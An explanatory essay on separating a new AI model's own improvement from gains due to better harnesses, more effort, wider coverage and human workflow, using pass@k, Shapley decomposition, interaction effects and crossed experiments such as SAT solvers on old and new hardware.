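# Separating model improvement from better harnesses and greater effort in claims about new AI models

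## What is being compared when a new AI model beats the one before it?

AI companies release new language models every few months, usually with evidence that the new model outperforms the old one, such as a higher score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme), more bugs fixed, or a theorem proved. A language model by itself turns text, and sometimes images or video, into an output. To carry out a long piece of work, it also needs software around it, computing time, material to work on, and people who choose the work and check the results. All of these can change between releases, so crediting the new model requires measuring how much of the improvement came from it and how much came from the other changes.

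### A made-up release

Suppose a company announces that its new model, B, found 96 security flaws in a widely used database program, where its previous model, A, had found 12. The company and the numbers are fictional. Behind the announcement lie these differences:

| | Model A, last year | Model B, this year |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | File reader and command line | The same, plus a debugger and an automatic attempt to reproduce each suspected flaw |
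| Effort | 1 attempt per file: 400 attempts, $2,000 in model charges | 5 attempts per file: 12,000 attempts, $96,000 in model charges |
| Coverage | 400 of 4,000 files | 2,400 of 4,000 files |
| Workflow | One engineer, reading reports on spare afternoons | Three engineers and a maintainer of the database, who picked files, merged duplicates and confirmed flaws |

The model is the trained network, fixed at release and called through an interface. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function from a context, meaning the material supplied to it, to an output. Some products combine several networks, so "the model" refers to the whole set, and the surrounding software selects which one to call at each step.

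That surrounding software is the harness. It builds the context, gives the model tools, retries failed steps, checks results and ends the run. Many writers call it a scaffold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. A model and a harness together make an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Claude Code, a coding tool made by the AI company Anthropic, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for something different, the software that hands out test tasks, records what happens and grades the results.

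Effort is the amount of resources used to get a result, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), attempts, money, machine time or human hours. These measures can grow at different rates. Model B's run took 30 times as many attempts as model A's but cost 48 times as much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, recovery and human review, by the number of successes. Counting only model charges, each flaw found cost about $167 last year and $1,000 this year. This does not show that B is the worse model, because the easier flaws may have been found first.

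Coverage is the share of the possible ground that someone searched, which here rose from a tenth of the files to six tenths. The total number of files is known, but the total number of flaws in the database is not, so the 96 flaws found cannot be expressed as a percentage of all the flaws. For open-ended work, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) requires reporting the number of distinct confirmed findings without presenting it as a fraction of all the vulnerabilities. Dividing by the number of files searched does not isolate the model's effect either. The yield rose from 3 flaws per hundred files to 4, but model B had five tries at each file, and last year's engineer may have started with the riskiest 400.

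The workflow is the human and organisational process around the harness, including choosing targets, removing duplicates, and checking and fixing suspected flaws. Two teams with the same agent and the same suspected flaws could easily confirm different numbers of them. More generally, the benefit of an AI tool depends on the task and the user's skill with it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as one reason laboratory results often fail to predict practical value.

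### How a harness runs a model

Here is how the harness in the example might take model B through one file:

1. The harness builds the context. It joins the standing instructions, a description of each tool, the task ("look for memory errors in this file") and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It sends this text to the model. The model's output is either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as running the database on a particular input.
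3. The harness runs the tool, normally in a sealed-off environment, and collects the result, perhaps a crash log.
4. It adds the result to the record. If the record is getting too long for the model to take in, the harness shortens it, often by calling the model to summarise the older parts.
5. It applies its stopping rules. A final answer may end the run, or the harness may test the answer first and send the model back to try again if the test fails. An exhausted budget ends the run too. Otherwise the loop returns to the first step.

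*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a loop with much the same phases. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses as its illustration a coding harness that resends the whole history (instructions, earlier reasoning, tool calls and their outputs) with every call to the model.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) formalize the loop in *MedicalHarness*. A harness $h$ consists of three procedures, $C_h$, $U_h$ and $T_h$. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ holds the history, files, plan and remaining budget. $C_h$ turns this state into a context, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$, and the model $m$ samples an action $a_t$ from $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$. $U_h$ then carries out the action, records the result and produces the next state, $s_{t+1}$. The cycle repeats until the stopping rule $T_h$ ends the run. Only $\pi_m$, the distribution of the model's responses, belongs to the model. If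 $C_h$ cuts a crash log in half to save space and drops the half that names the faulty function, the run may fail for a reason unrelated to the model.

We need a convention to separate harness from effort because budgets and retry limits are part of the software. The sensible one is to count the retry rule as part of the harness and the retries made as effort.

### Attempts and pass@k

Because a model's output is partly random, the same model in the same harness can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is called pass@1, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out,

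$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If an agent has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in one attempt, five independent attempts raise the chance to $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, without any improvement in the model.

For a set of tasks, one has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Suppose there are two flaws, one with a 20% chance of being found per attempt and one that the agent can never find. The average chance is again 10%, but five attempts now find only 34% of the flaws on average, because retrying helps only with the first. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that, in general, putting the average difficulty into the formula overestimates what repetition will achieve.

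In practice nobody knows $p$, and testers estimate pass@k from a finite number of runs. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Run the task $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ successes, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain none, so pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased downwards.

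A pass@k figure also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of $k$ samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A proof checker or a good set of software tests can come close to that oracle. Without one, five attempts may produce one real flaw and four false alarms, and the engineers have to sort them out. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, therefore treat finding a correct answer and identifying it as separate abilities. (Confusingly, they call the finding part "coverage", which in their paper means pass@k and has nothing to do with how many files anyone searched.)

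A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. An agent that books flights correctly 90% of the time gets five bookings in a row right only 59% of the time. Pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, rises with more attempts while pass^k falls, so a comparison of two models means little unless the reader knows which measure the company used and with what $k$.

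### Elicitation, and why scores tend to run low

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques including prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. These don't add a factor to the five in the example, because they work through the harness and the effort. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, is harder to classify because it alters the network, so strictly speaking a different model takes the test.

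Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there is no clear point at which elicitation is sufficient, since testers can always find some further way to improve the result. A measured score is therefore usually a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the general argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing a task shows that a system has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because a better prompt, another tool or a different harness might have changed the outcome. Testers have no principled way to show that they have tried everything. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) add in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a model tested on a tight budget may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

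A score is only usually a lower bound on what a model can do with good support, because some errors push scores up. The model may have seen the test questions in training (contamination), or lenient marking may accept wrong answers. Even a valid lower bound doesn't guarantee the same performance in ordinary use, where results are often worse than in a controlled test.

A model's score is a lower bound on what it can do, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the real gap between the models. Suppose model A scores 30% and model B scores 50%. If the testers got nearly the best possible score from B, but A could have scored 45%, the real gap is about 5 points. If instead A was near its best and B could have scored 70%, the gap is about 40 points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities, with no account of how the testers elicited them, is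 a claim about a testing configuration. That seems right, and it applies even more to comparisons, which involve two configurations.

### Three questions put to one number

The five factors can go into one expression. Write the expected outcome as

$$Y = f(M, H, E, C, W),$$

where the letters stand for model, harness, effort, coverage and workflow. The announcement sets $f(M_B, H_1, E_1, C_1, W_1) = 96$ against $f(M_A, H_0, E_0, C_0, W_0) = 12$, treating the two observed counts as if they were the expected ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use a shorter form for benchmarks, $B(M, H)$. It is shorter because a benchmark fixes the list of tasks and mostly leaves people out, and because testers tend to write the effort limit into the harness.

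Readers of the announcement may want to know how much better the new model is when the rest of the system stays the same, which is $f(M_B, H, E, C, W) - f(M_A, H, E, C, W)$. A firm that has built its own harness and is considering swapping the model needs to know this difference, and so does a researcher who tracks the progress of models. The difference has no single value because it depends on which harness, budget, files and people stay fixed.

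A firm that buys the finished product wants to know instead how much better the whole system is. This comparison should change the harness along with the model, because the firm gets both, and keep the files, staff and budget the same: $f(M_B, H_1, E, C, W) - f(M_A, H_0, E, C, W)$.

The people who rely on the database care about how much more was achieved, which is the difference of 84 flaws. That gain is real whatever caused it. This is also the kind of gain we see in a field result, which is an achievement in real work reported without a controlled comparison, such as the flaws that AI models found in the Firefox browser in 2026.

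Readers can go wrong when they take the answer to one comparison as the answer to another. A security team that reads "eight times as many flaws" as a fact about model B may run B in last year's setup and expect 96 flaws from 400 files. Conversely, someone who sees B gain little in the old harness may dismiss the release, even though B with the new debugger is far better than anything the company had before. Zhang and colleagues make a related complaint about benchmark scores, which people read as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress or a property of the agent. They think only the agent reading is well defined as scores now stand. A comparison of models can also be well defined, but only if it names the harness.

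### Why the causes move together

Two possible causes of an effect are confounded when they change at the same time, so that nobody can tell from the results alone which one caused it. For example, if a gardener switches to new seed and new fertiliser in the same spring and gets a better crop, the effects of the seed and the fertiliser are confounded.

AI developers often change several things at once, for ordinary commercial reasons. They upgrade their harnesses when they upgrade their models, often because the new model can use a tool or follow a long instruction that the old one couldn't. Harnesses can also influence how models are trained. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that developers reportedly train some models for use with particular harnesses. Budgets tend to grow when a model makes good use of them, and an impressive early result attracts more engineers. The staff have also had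 another year of practice.

Harnesses also change between model releases, and much more often than developers retrain models. Updates can install automatically. Ben Sghaier and colleagues observe that if the tool then gets worse, users typically blame the model. Confounding can therefore hide a model's improvement or make it seem to have declined when it hasn't, as well as make a new release look better than it is.

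*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) warns that the harnesses behind the best public scores for each model, which it uses for one of its own estimates, almost always differ from one data point to the next. A chart of such scores therefore shows the combined change in models and harnesses. Adding more scores would measure that combined change more precisely, but would not show how much of it came from the models.

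The company could also run the combinations that the announcement skipped, testing model A with this year's harness, budget, files and staff, and model B with last year's. Those two runs would largely separate the effect of the model from the effect of everything around it, though dividing the gain takes some arithmetic when the parts depend on one another. The runs cost money and don't help promote a new product, and the old model may no longer be on sale when someone asks for them.

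## How can a gain be divided when several things changed at once?

Suppose a company does run the missing combinations. It tests an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness, with the same tasks, budget and staff throughout, and gets these made-up success rates:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 60% |

The whole upgrade gained 40 percentage points, and the company wants to know how many of them came from the model.

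### The order of substitution

One method is to change the model and the harness one at a time and credit each with the points gained when it changes. If the company swaps the model first, the score rises from 20% to 35%, and the new harness then raises it to 60%. The model gets 15 points and the harness 25. If the company swaps the harness first, the score goes from 20% to 30% to 60%, so the harness gets 10 points and the model 30. The two calculations draw on the same four scores and each adds up to 40 points, but the model gets twice as much credit when the harness is swapped first.

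The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the two changes. The new model alone adds 15 points and the new harness alone adds 10, but together they add 40. The extra 15 points ($60 - 35 - 30 + 20$) appear only when both changes are in place, perhaps because the new harness includes a debugger that the old model can't use well. Adding the changes one at a time credits all 15 of these points to whichever change comes last.

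The usual compromise is to average each change's contribution over the possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, and economists call each member's share its Shapley value. Here the model's share is $(15 + 30)/2 = 22.5$ points and the harness's is $(10 + 25)/2 = 17.5$. Each share equals what that change adds alone plus half of the interaction.

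Only this rule satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the whole gain, a change that never affects the score gets nothing, changes that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and when two scores are added, each change's share is the sum of its shares for the separate scores. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) mentions properties of this kind in support of the average. But the equal-shares condition, which splits the interaction in half, is a convention about fairness. It credits the model with 7.5 of the 15 joint points without evidence from the agent that the model caused them. Swapping the model adds 15 points in the old harness and 30 in the new one, so the model's 22.5-point share is an average that matches neither gain.

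Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proposes reporting the effect of each change alone and the interaction between them separately. Here, the new model alone adds 15 points, the new harness alone adds 10, and the interaction adds 15. These figures don't depend on the order of the changes, but they do depend on starting from the old system. Starting from the new system instead, switching back to the old model lowers the score by 30 points, and switching back to the old harness lowers it by 25.

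In some experiments, each change gets nearly the same credit whichever is counted first. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) tested two language models, Kimi and Qwen, with two methods of repairing faulty accelerator kernels (small programs that run on AI chips). One method, Debug-Agent, beat the other by 22.2 points with Qwen and 18.5 with Kimi. Kimi beat Qwen by 11.1 points with Debug-Agent and 14.8 with the other method. The interaction is therefore −3.7 points, which may reflect a single task, since all four differences are multiples of 3.7.

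An interaction is also harder to measure than a gain, because it combines the random error of four scores. If the company in the example ran 100 tasks once in each cell, and the four runs were independent, its 15-point interaction would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, so there might be no interaction at all. The margin on the model's 22.5-point average gain would be about 9 points. Using the same tasks in every cell usually narrows both margins.

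### Three changes, eight scores, six orders

Now suppose the company also raised the budget for each task. It needs four more scores:

| | Old harness, small budget | New harness, small budget | Old harness, large budget | New harness, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| New model | 35% | 60% | 45% | 80% |

The gain is now 60 points, and there are six orders in which to make the three changes:

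| Order of changes | Model | Harness | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, harness, effort | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Model, effort, harness | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Harness, model, effort | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Harness, effort, model | 42 | 10 | 8 |
| Effort, model, harness | 21 | 35 | 4 |
| Effort, harness, model | 42 | 14 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley)** | **27.5** | **21.5** | **11** |

The model's credit ranges from 15 points to 42, partly because the interaction between model and harness grows from 15 points on the small budget to 21 on the large one. That 6-point difference is a three-way interaction, which the Shapley average splits equally among the three factors.

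In general, $n$ changes produce $2^n$ cells and $n!$ orders. If $v(S)$ is the gain from making only the changes in the set $S$, the share of change $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

All five factors (model, harness, effort, coverage and workflow) would give 32 cells and 120 orders. The division also depends on how the factors are grouped. If the company counts the harness and the budget as a single change, only two orders remain. The model's credit is then 15 or 42, and its average is 28.5 instead of 27.5.

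Researchers do test every combination of changes when each test takes few resources. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. The tools were a specialised translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler, and a search for definitions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covered all 32 combinations of five harness components and computed exact Shapley values. It also counted 183 violations of diminishing returns, cases where a component helped more when other components were already present. When such violations occur, a developer who adds components one at a time, choosing the best-looking one at each step, can miss the best combination.

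Running only some of the cells saves money but mixes effects together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the design and training of small language models, using a balanced 16 of the 32 combinations and running each twice. It warns that some effects then become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. Suppose the company runs only four of its eight cells: each change alone, and all three together. The two runs with the new model average 57.5% and the two with the old model average 27%, a difference of 30.5 points. But the model's true effect, averaged equally over all four combinations of harness and effort, is 27 points. The extra 3.5 points come from the interaction between harness and effort, which these four runs cannot separate from the effect of the model. A release announcement that compares only one old system with one new system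 mixes all the effects together.

### The same scores in log-odds

Percentage points are only one way of measuring a gain. The log-odds of a success rate $p$ are $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, a scale that stretches out near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 units, while a rise from 89% to 99%, also ten points, is 2.5 units. Here is the two-by-two example on both scales, with shares of the total gain in brackets:

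| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 40 | 1.79 |
| Model changed first | 15 (38%) | 0.77 (43%) |
| Model changed last | 30 (75%) | 1.25 (70%) |
| Model, Shapley average | 22.5 (56%) | 1.01 (56%) |
| Interaction | 15 (38%) | 0.49 (27%) |

In log-odds, the average share hardly changes, but the interaction is a much smaller part of the gain. If the score with both changes had been 48% instead of 60%, the interaction would have been 3 percentage points, but almost zero in log-odds. Whether two changes interact therefore depends partly on the unit used.

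On harder tasks, the average share can also depend on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or log-odds. For example, an old system might succeed 1% of the time, rising to 10% with only the new model, 2% with only the new harness and 50% with both. The model's Shapley share is then 58% in points and 68% in log-odds, because the tenfold rise from 1% to 10% is a large step in log-odds.

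Points make sense for a firm that wants to know how many more tasks it will get done. Log-odds suit a researcher who treats the score as a sign of some underlying ability and doesn't want gains near the ceiling to look small. Calculating the split on both scales is an easy check. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* did so for algorithms, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and data. It attributes 41.6% of the improvement between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the much later ViT-e to algorithms when measured in accuracy, and 40.2% when measured in log-odds.

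### When a score is missing

Often one of the four scores doesn't exist. The company may have withdrawn the old model before anyone tried it in the new harness, or the old model may be unable to call the new tools. Call the missing score $x$. The other three scores still show that the new model adds 15 points in the old harness, and that the new harness adds 25 points to the new model. But the model's Shapley share is $(15 + 60 - x)/2 = 37.5 - x/2$, and no reanalysis of the three known scores can supply $x$. Assumptions can only narrow the range:

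| Assumption | Possible values of $x$ | Model's Shapley share of the 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −12.5 to 37.5 |
| Neither upgrade ever lowers a score | 20% to 60% | 7.5 to 27.5 |
| As above, and the interaction is not negative | 20% to 45% | 15 to 27.5 |

If the company has published only the 20% and 60% scores, the model's share of the gain could be anything from 0 to all 40 points, even assuming that no upgrade lowers the score.

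How to treat a missing score depends on why it is missing. A withdrawn model would have had some definite score in the new harness, but nobody can now measure it, so the bounds apply. If the old model is available but can't call the new tools, the company can still run it in the new harness and record its score. If that score is 20%, as though the new tools were absent, the interaction is 25 points, which is a real finding that the tools add nothing without the new model. An engineer could write an adapter to let the old model use the tools, but that would create a third harness.

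Some researchers predict the results of untested combinations with a formula fitted to published results, so any error in the formula carries over to the shares. The shares for image classifiers above were calculated this way because nobody trained AlexNet's design with ViT-e's computing budget. The formula used the year as a proxy for the quality of the algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) made a similar Shapley division and found weak support for the view that growth in computing had mattered more than better algorithms since 2014.

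*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) instead subtracts the effects of effort and overfitting from the total gain. The researcher first measures the gain $\Delta S$ of an improved harness over the original and checks that it is larger than chance would produce. The researcher then gives the original harness as much computing as the improved one uses, and attributes the rise in its score, $T$, to effort. Next, the researcher removes any features of the improved harness that overfit the test and records the fall in its score as $O$. The remainder, $G = \Delta S - O - T$, is an upper limit on the improvement that would carry over to other tasks. This method fixes the order in which the changes are substituted. Because $T$ is measured on the original harness, $G$ includes any benefit that requires both the extra computing and the new design.

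### The same problem in economics

Economists faced this problem long before AI, when measuring how much prices had risen. A price index compares the cost of a fixed basket of goods in two years. Suppose bread rises from $1 to $2 while cake stays at $2, and shoppers switch from 10 loaves and 5 cakes to 5 loaves and 10 cakes. The cost of the old basket rises 50%, from $20 to $30, while the cost of the new basket rises 20%, from $25 to $30. The Laspeyres index uses the old basket and the Paasche index uses the new one, just as one can measure a model's effect in the old harness or in the new. Fisher's index compromises, much as Shapley's method does, by taking the geometric mean of the two, which here gives a rise of about 34%.

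The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition does something similar for a gap between two groups, typically in wages. Suppose workers in group A average 14 years of education and earn $2 an hour for each year, while those in group B average 12 years and earn $1.50 for each. The averages are $28 and $18. With $X$ for years of education and $\beta$ for pay per year, the $10 gap is

$$(X_A - X_B)\,\beta_B + X_B\,(\beta_A - \beta_B) + (X_A - X_B)(\beta_A - \beta_B) = 3 + 6 + 1.$$

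Education accounts for $3 of the gap at group B's rate of pay and $4 at group A's. The $1 difference is the interaction, and an analyst has to assign it to education or to the rate of pay, split it between them, or report it separately.

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a related method for differences between two rates, which separates a change in the mix of cases from a change in the rate within each kind of case. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods share an aim but coincide only in special circumstances. Kitagawa's method would suit a change in coverage. If this year's search for security flaws included more of the risky files, part of the increase in flaws found would come from the mix of files and part from finding more in each kind of file.

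### Old and new solvers on old and new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports a crossed experiment on whether better solvers or faster computers contributed more to two decades of progress in SAT solving. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. The experiment compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one.

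The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). The old computer was a Pentium III from 1999 and the new one a Xeon server from 2019. Every solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The three solvers in each group solved, on average:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
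|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 formulas on average, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new machine, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. They did not divide the total gain, but their averages are enough to do so. New solvers alone add 41 formulas, new hardware alone adds 27, and the two together add 138. The interaction is therefore 70 formulas, about half of the gain. The Shapley average gives the solvers 76 and the hardware 62. These shares differ by 14, the same as the difference between 94 and 80, and this equality always holds with two factors. In log-odds the interaction rises to 63% of the gain, so its large size doesn't come from the choice of scale.

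The individual results suggest a reason for it. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, solved 195 formulas on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, fewer than siege solved on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Grasp gained almost nothing from 20 years of hardware improvements, solving 73 formulas on the old machine and 76 on the new one. The comparison also depends on how solved formulas are counted. If a formula counts as solved when any solver in the group solves it, the two mixed teams tie at 124.

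Even this experiment had missing cells. BerkMin, a well-known early solver, survived only as a compiled program that would not run on a modern system. The experiment also left out the more recent competition formulas, some of which were too large for the old machine. The result therefore covers only the solvers that survived and the problems that both generations could attempt. It also excludes progress in operating systems and compilers, because both computers used modern ones. Old AI models available only through a company's interface are even harder to preserve, because nobody outside the company has a copy.

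### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement (a tool, a prompt or a harness, for example).
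2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

Toolformer is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute as training Toolformer, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5.

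These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers without running new experiments. A gain of 20 on one test is worth less than 20 times the training compute, because more training improves many skills at once. The unit also leaves out the cost of running the system. An agent called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a coding test but cost about 80 times as much to run. For claims about new models, the unit therefore doesn't separate the effect of a better harness from that of greater effort.

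Giving the gain as a single number also assumes that an enhancement is worth the same at every scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against training compute. If an innovation shifts the line to the left without changing its slope, the gain is the same everywhere, but if it makes the line steeper, the gain grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found a gain that grows with compute when it compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. On Epoch AI's reading of the paper's curves, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ calculations and 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$. The paper therefore replaces the single multiplier with a function $f(C)$, where the new method needs only $C/f(C)$ compute to match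 the old method at compute $C$. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that help only with more compute.

Compute-equivalent gains don't simply multiply, either. Gundlach and colleagues tested several innovations separately and found gains that multiplied to 21.7, but the innovations together gave a gain of only 7.9. The choice of reference model can matter even more. They estimate that one series of models improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

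Whether two gains seem independent can depend on how they are measured. In a 2026 experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained small models with every combination of seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 and seven collections of training data. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Yet for test scores at a fixed compute budget, a model that simply added a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the two were mostly independent. That conclusion fits the test scores, but the gains in compute efficiency overlap heavily.

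Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the unit to models that developers train to reason at length before answering. It estimates a gain of around 10-fold, with wide uncertainty. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it divides the gain about evenly between the extra training and the longer thinking. The calculation moves from the previous model to the new model without extended thinking, then switches the thinking on, so it adds the two changes in only one order. It does not include a result for the previous model with an equally long thinking budget. If the training mainly taught the model to use long thinking well, much of the half credited to thinking comes from the interaction between the two changes.

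### Is it meaningless to divide a joint result?

A critic could object that there is no correct way to divide such a gain. A room 3 metres wide and 5 metres long has an area of 15 square metres, and nobody can say how many of them the width contributed. Zhang and colleagues consider this objection to separating model from harness: an agent in use is a combination of the two, so crediting one part is a category error. They accept this as a description of agents in use, but reply that anyone comparing models has to isolate what the model contributes. Their reply is a good defence of comparing two models in a stated harness, but it doesn't justify crediting the model with half of the gain from an interaction.

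The objection loses its force when little of the increase depends on both changes together. If a builder enlarges the room from 3 metres by 5 to 3.1 by 5.2, the area grows by 1.12 square metres. The extra width alone would have added 0.5 and the extra length alone 0.6, so only 0.02 depends on both. Dividing this increase is sensible, even though dividing the original 15 square metres was not. If the builder instead doubles both dimensions, the part that depends on both is a third of the increase.

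Agents vary in the same way. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office work, tried two additions to a harness, called "skills" and "meta", separately and together. With the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, each was worth about 50 points alone, and so were both together. Its authors think the remaining tasks were simply too hard. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the measured interaction was only −9 points, which could be chance. The table puts the cases side by side, in percentage points:

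| Case | Each change alone | Both | Interaction | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel repair: model, method | 14.8, 22.2 | 33.3 | −3.7 | 13.0, 20.4 |
| Made-up example: model, harness | 15, 10 | 40 | 15 | 22.5, 17.5 |
| SAT: solvers, hardware | 20.5, 13.7 | 69.2 | 35 | 38, 31.2 |
| ClawsBench with Gemini 3.1 Pro: skills, meta | 47, 54 | 50 | −51 | 21.5, 28.5 |

For kernel repair, the model's credit is between 11.1 and 14.8 points whatever order the changes are counted in, so "about 13 points from the model" is an accurate and useful summary. For ClawsBench, the Shapley share of "meta" is 28.5 points, but removing "meta" from the full system lowers the score by about 3 points, so an engineer who used the share to predict that loss would be badly wrong. Someone with a 1999 computer who expected 38 points from new solvers would get 20.5.

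There is no agreed threshold for calling an interaction large. A simple practice is to report each factor's credit as a range between the gain from changing it first and the gain from changing it last. With two factors, the width of that range is the size of the interaction. The average is a fair summary if the range is narrow compared with the total gain. Otherwise, the four scores are more useful, because readers can pick the comparison that matches the system they already have.

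## How much does a score change when only the harness changes?

Researchers have measured the harness's effect on scores directly by running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks. Across many models from 2025 and 2026, the reported differences range from undetectable to more than 40 points out of 100. Part of that range comes from other things that changed along with the harness, such as the tools, the spending or a fault in the connection to the model.

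### Three harnesses, five models and 139 questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered an experiment of this kind, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2.

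The simplest harness was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model takes three roles, dividing up the task, carrying out the parts with tools, and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then receives the plan and the tools in a fresh prompt. Five models each attempted every question three times in every harness, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished.

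The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses. It has two columns for Level 2 because a technical fault spoiled many of the runs with Anthropic's models.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
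| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points, at Level 2, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. A gap that large can reverse a ranking. With the faulty runs excluded, Opus beat Gemini by about 9 points in Planner-Actor-Rater and lost to it by about 13 in ReAct.

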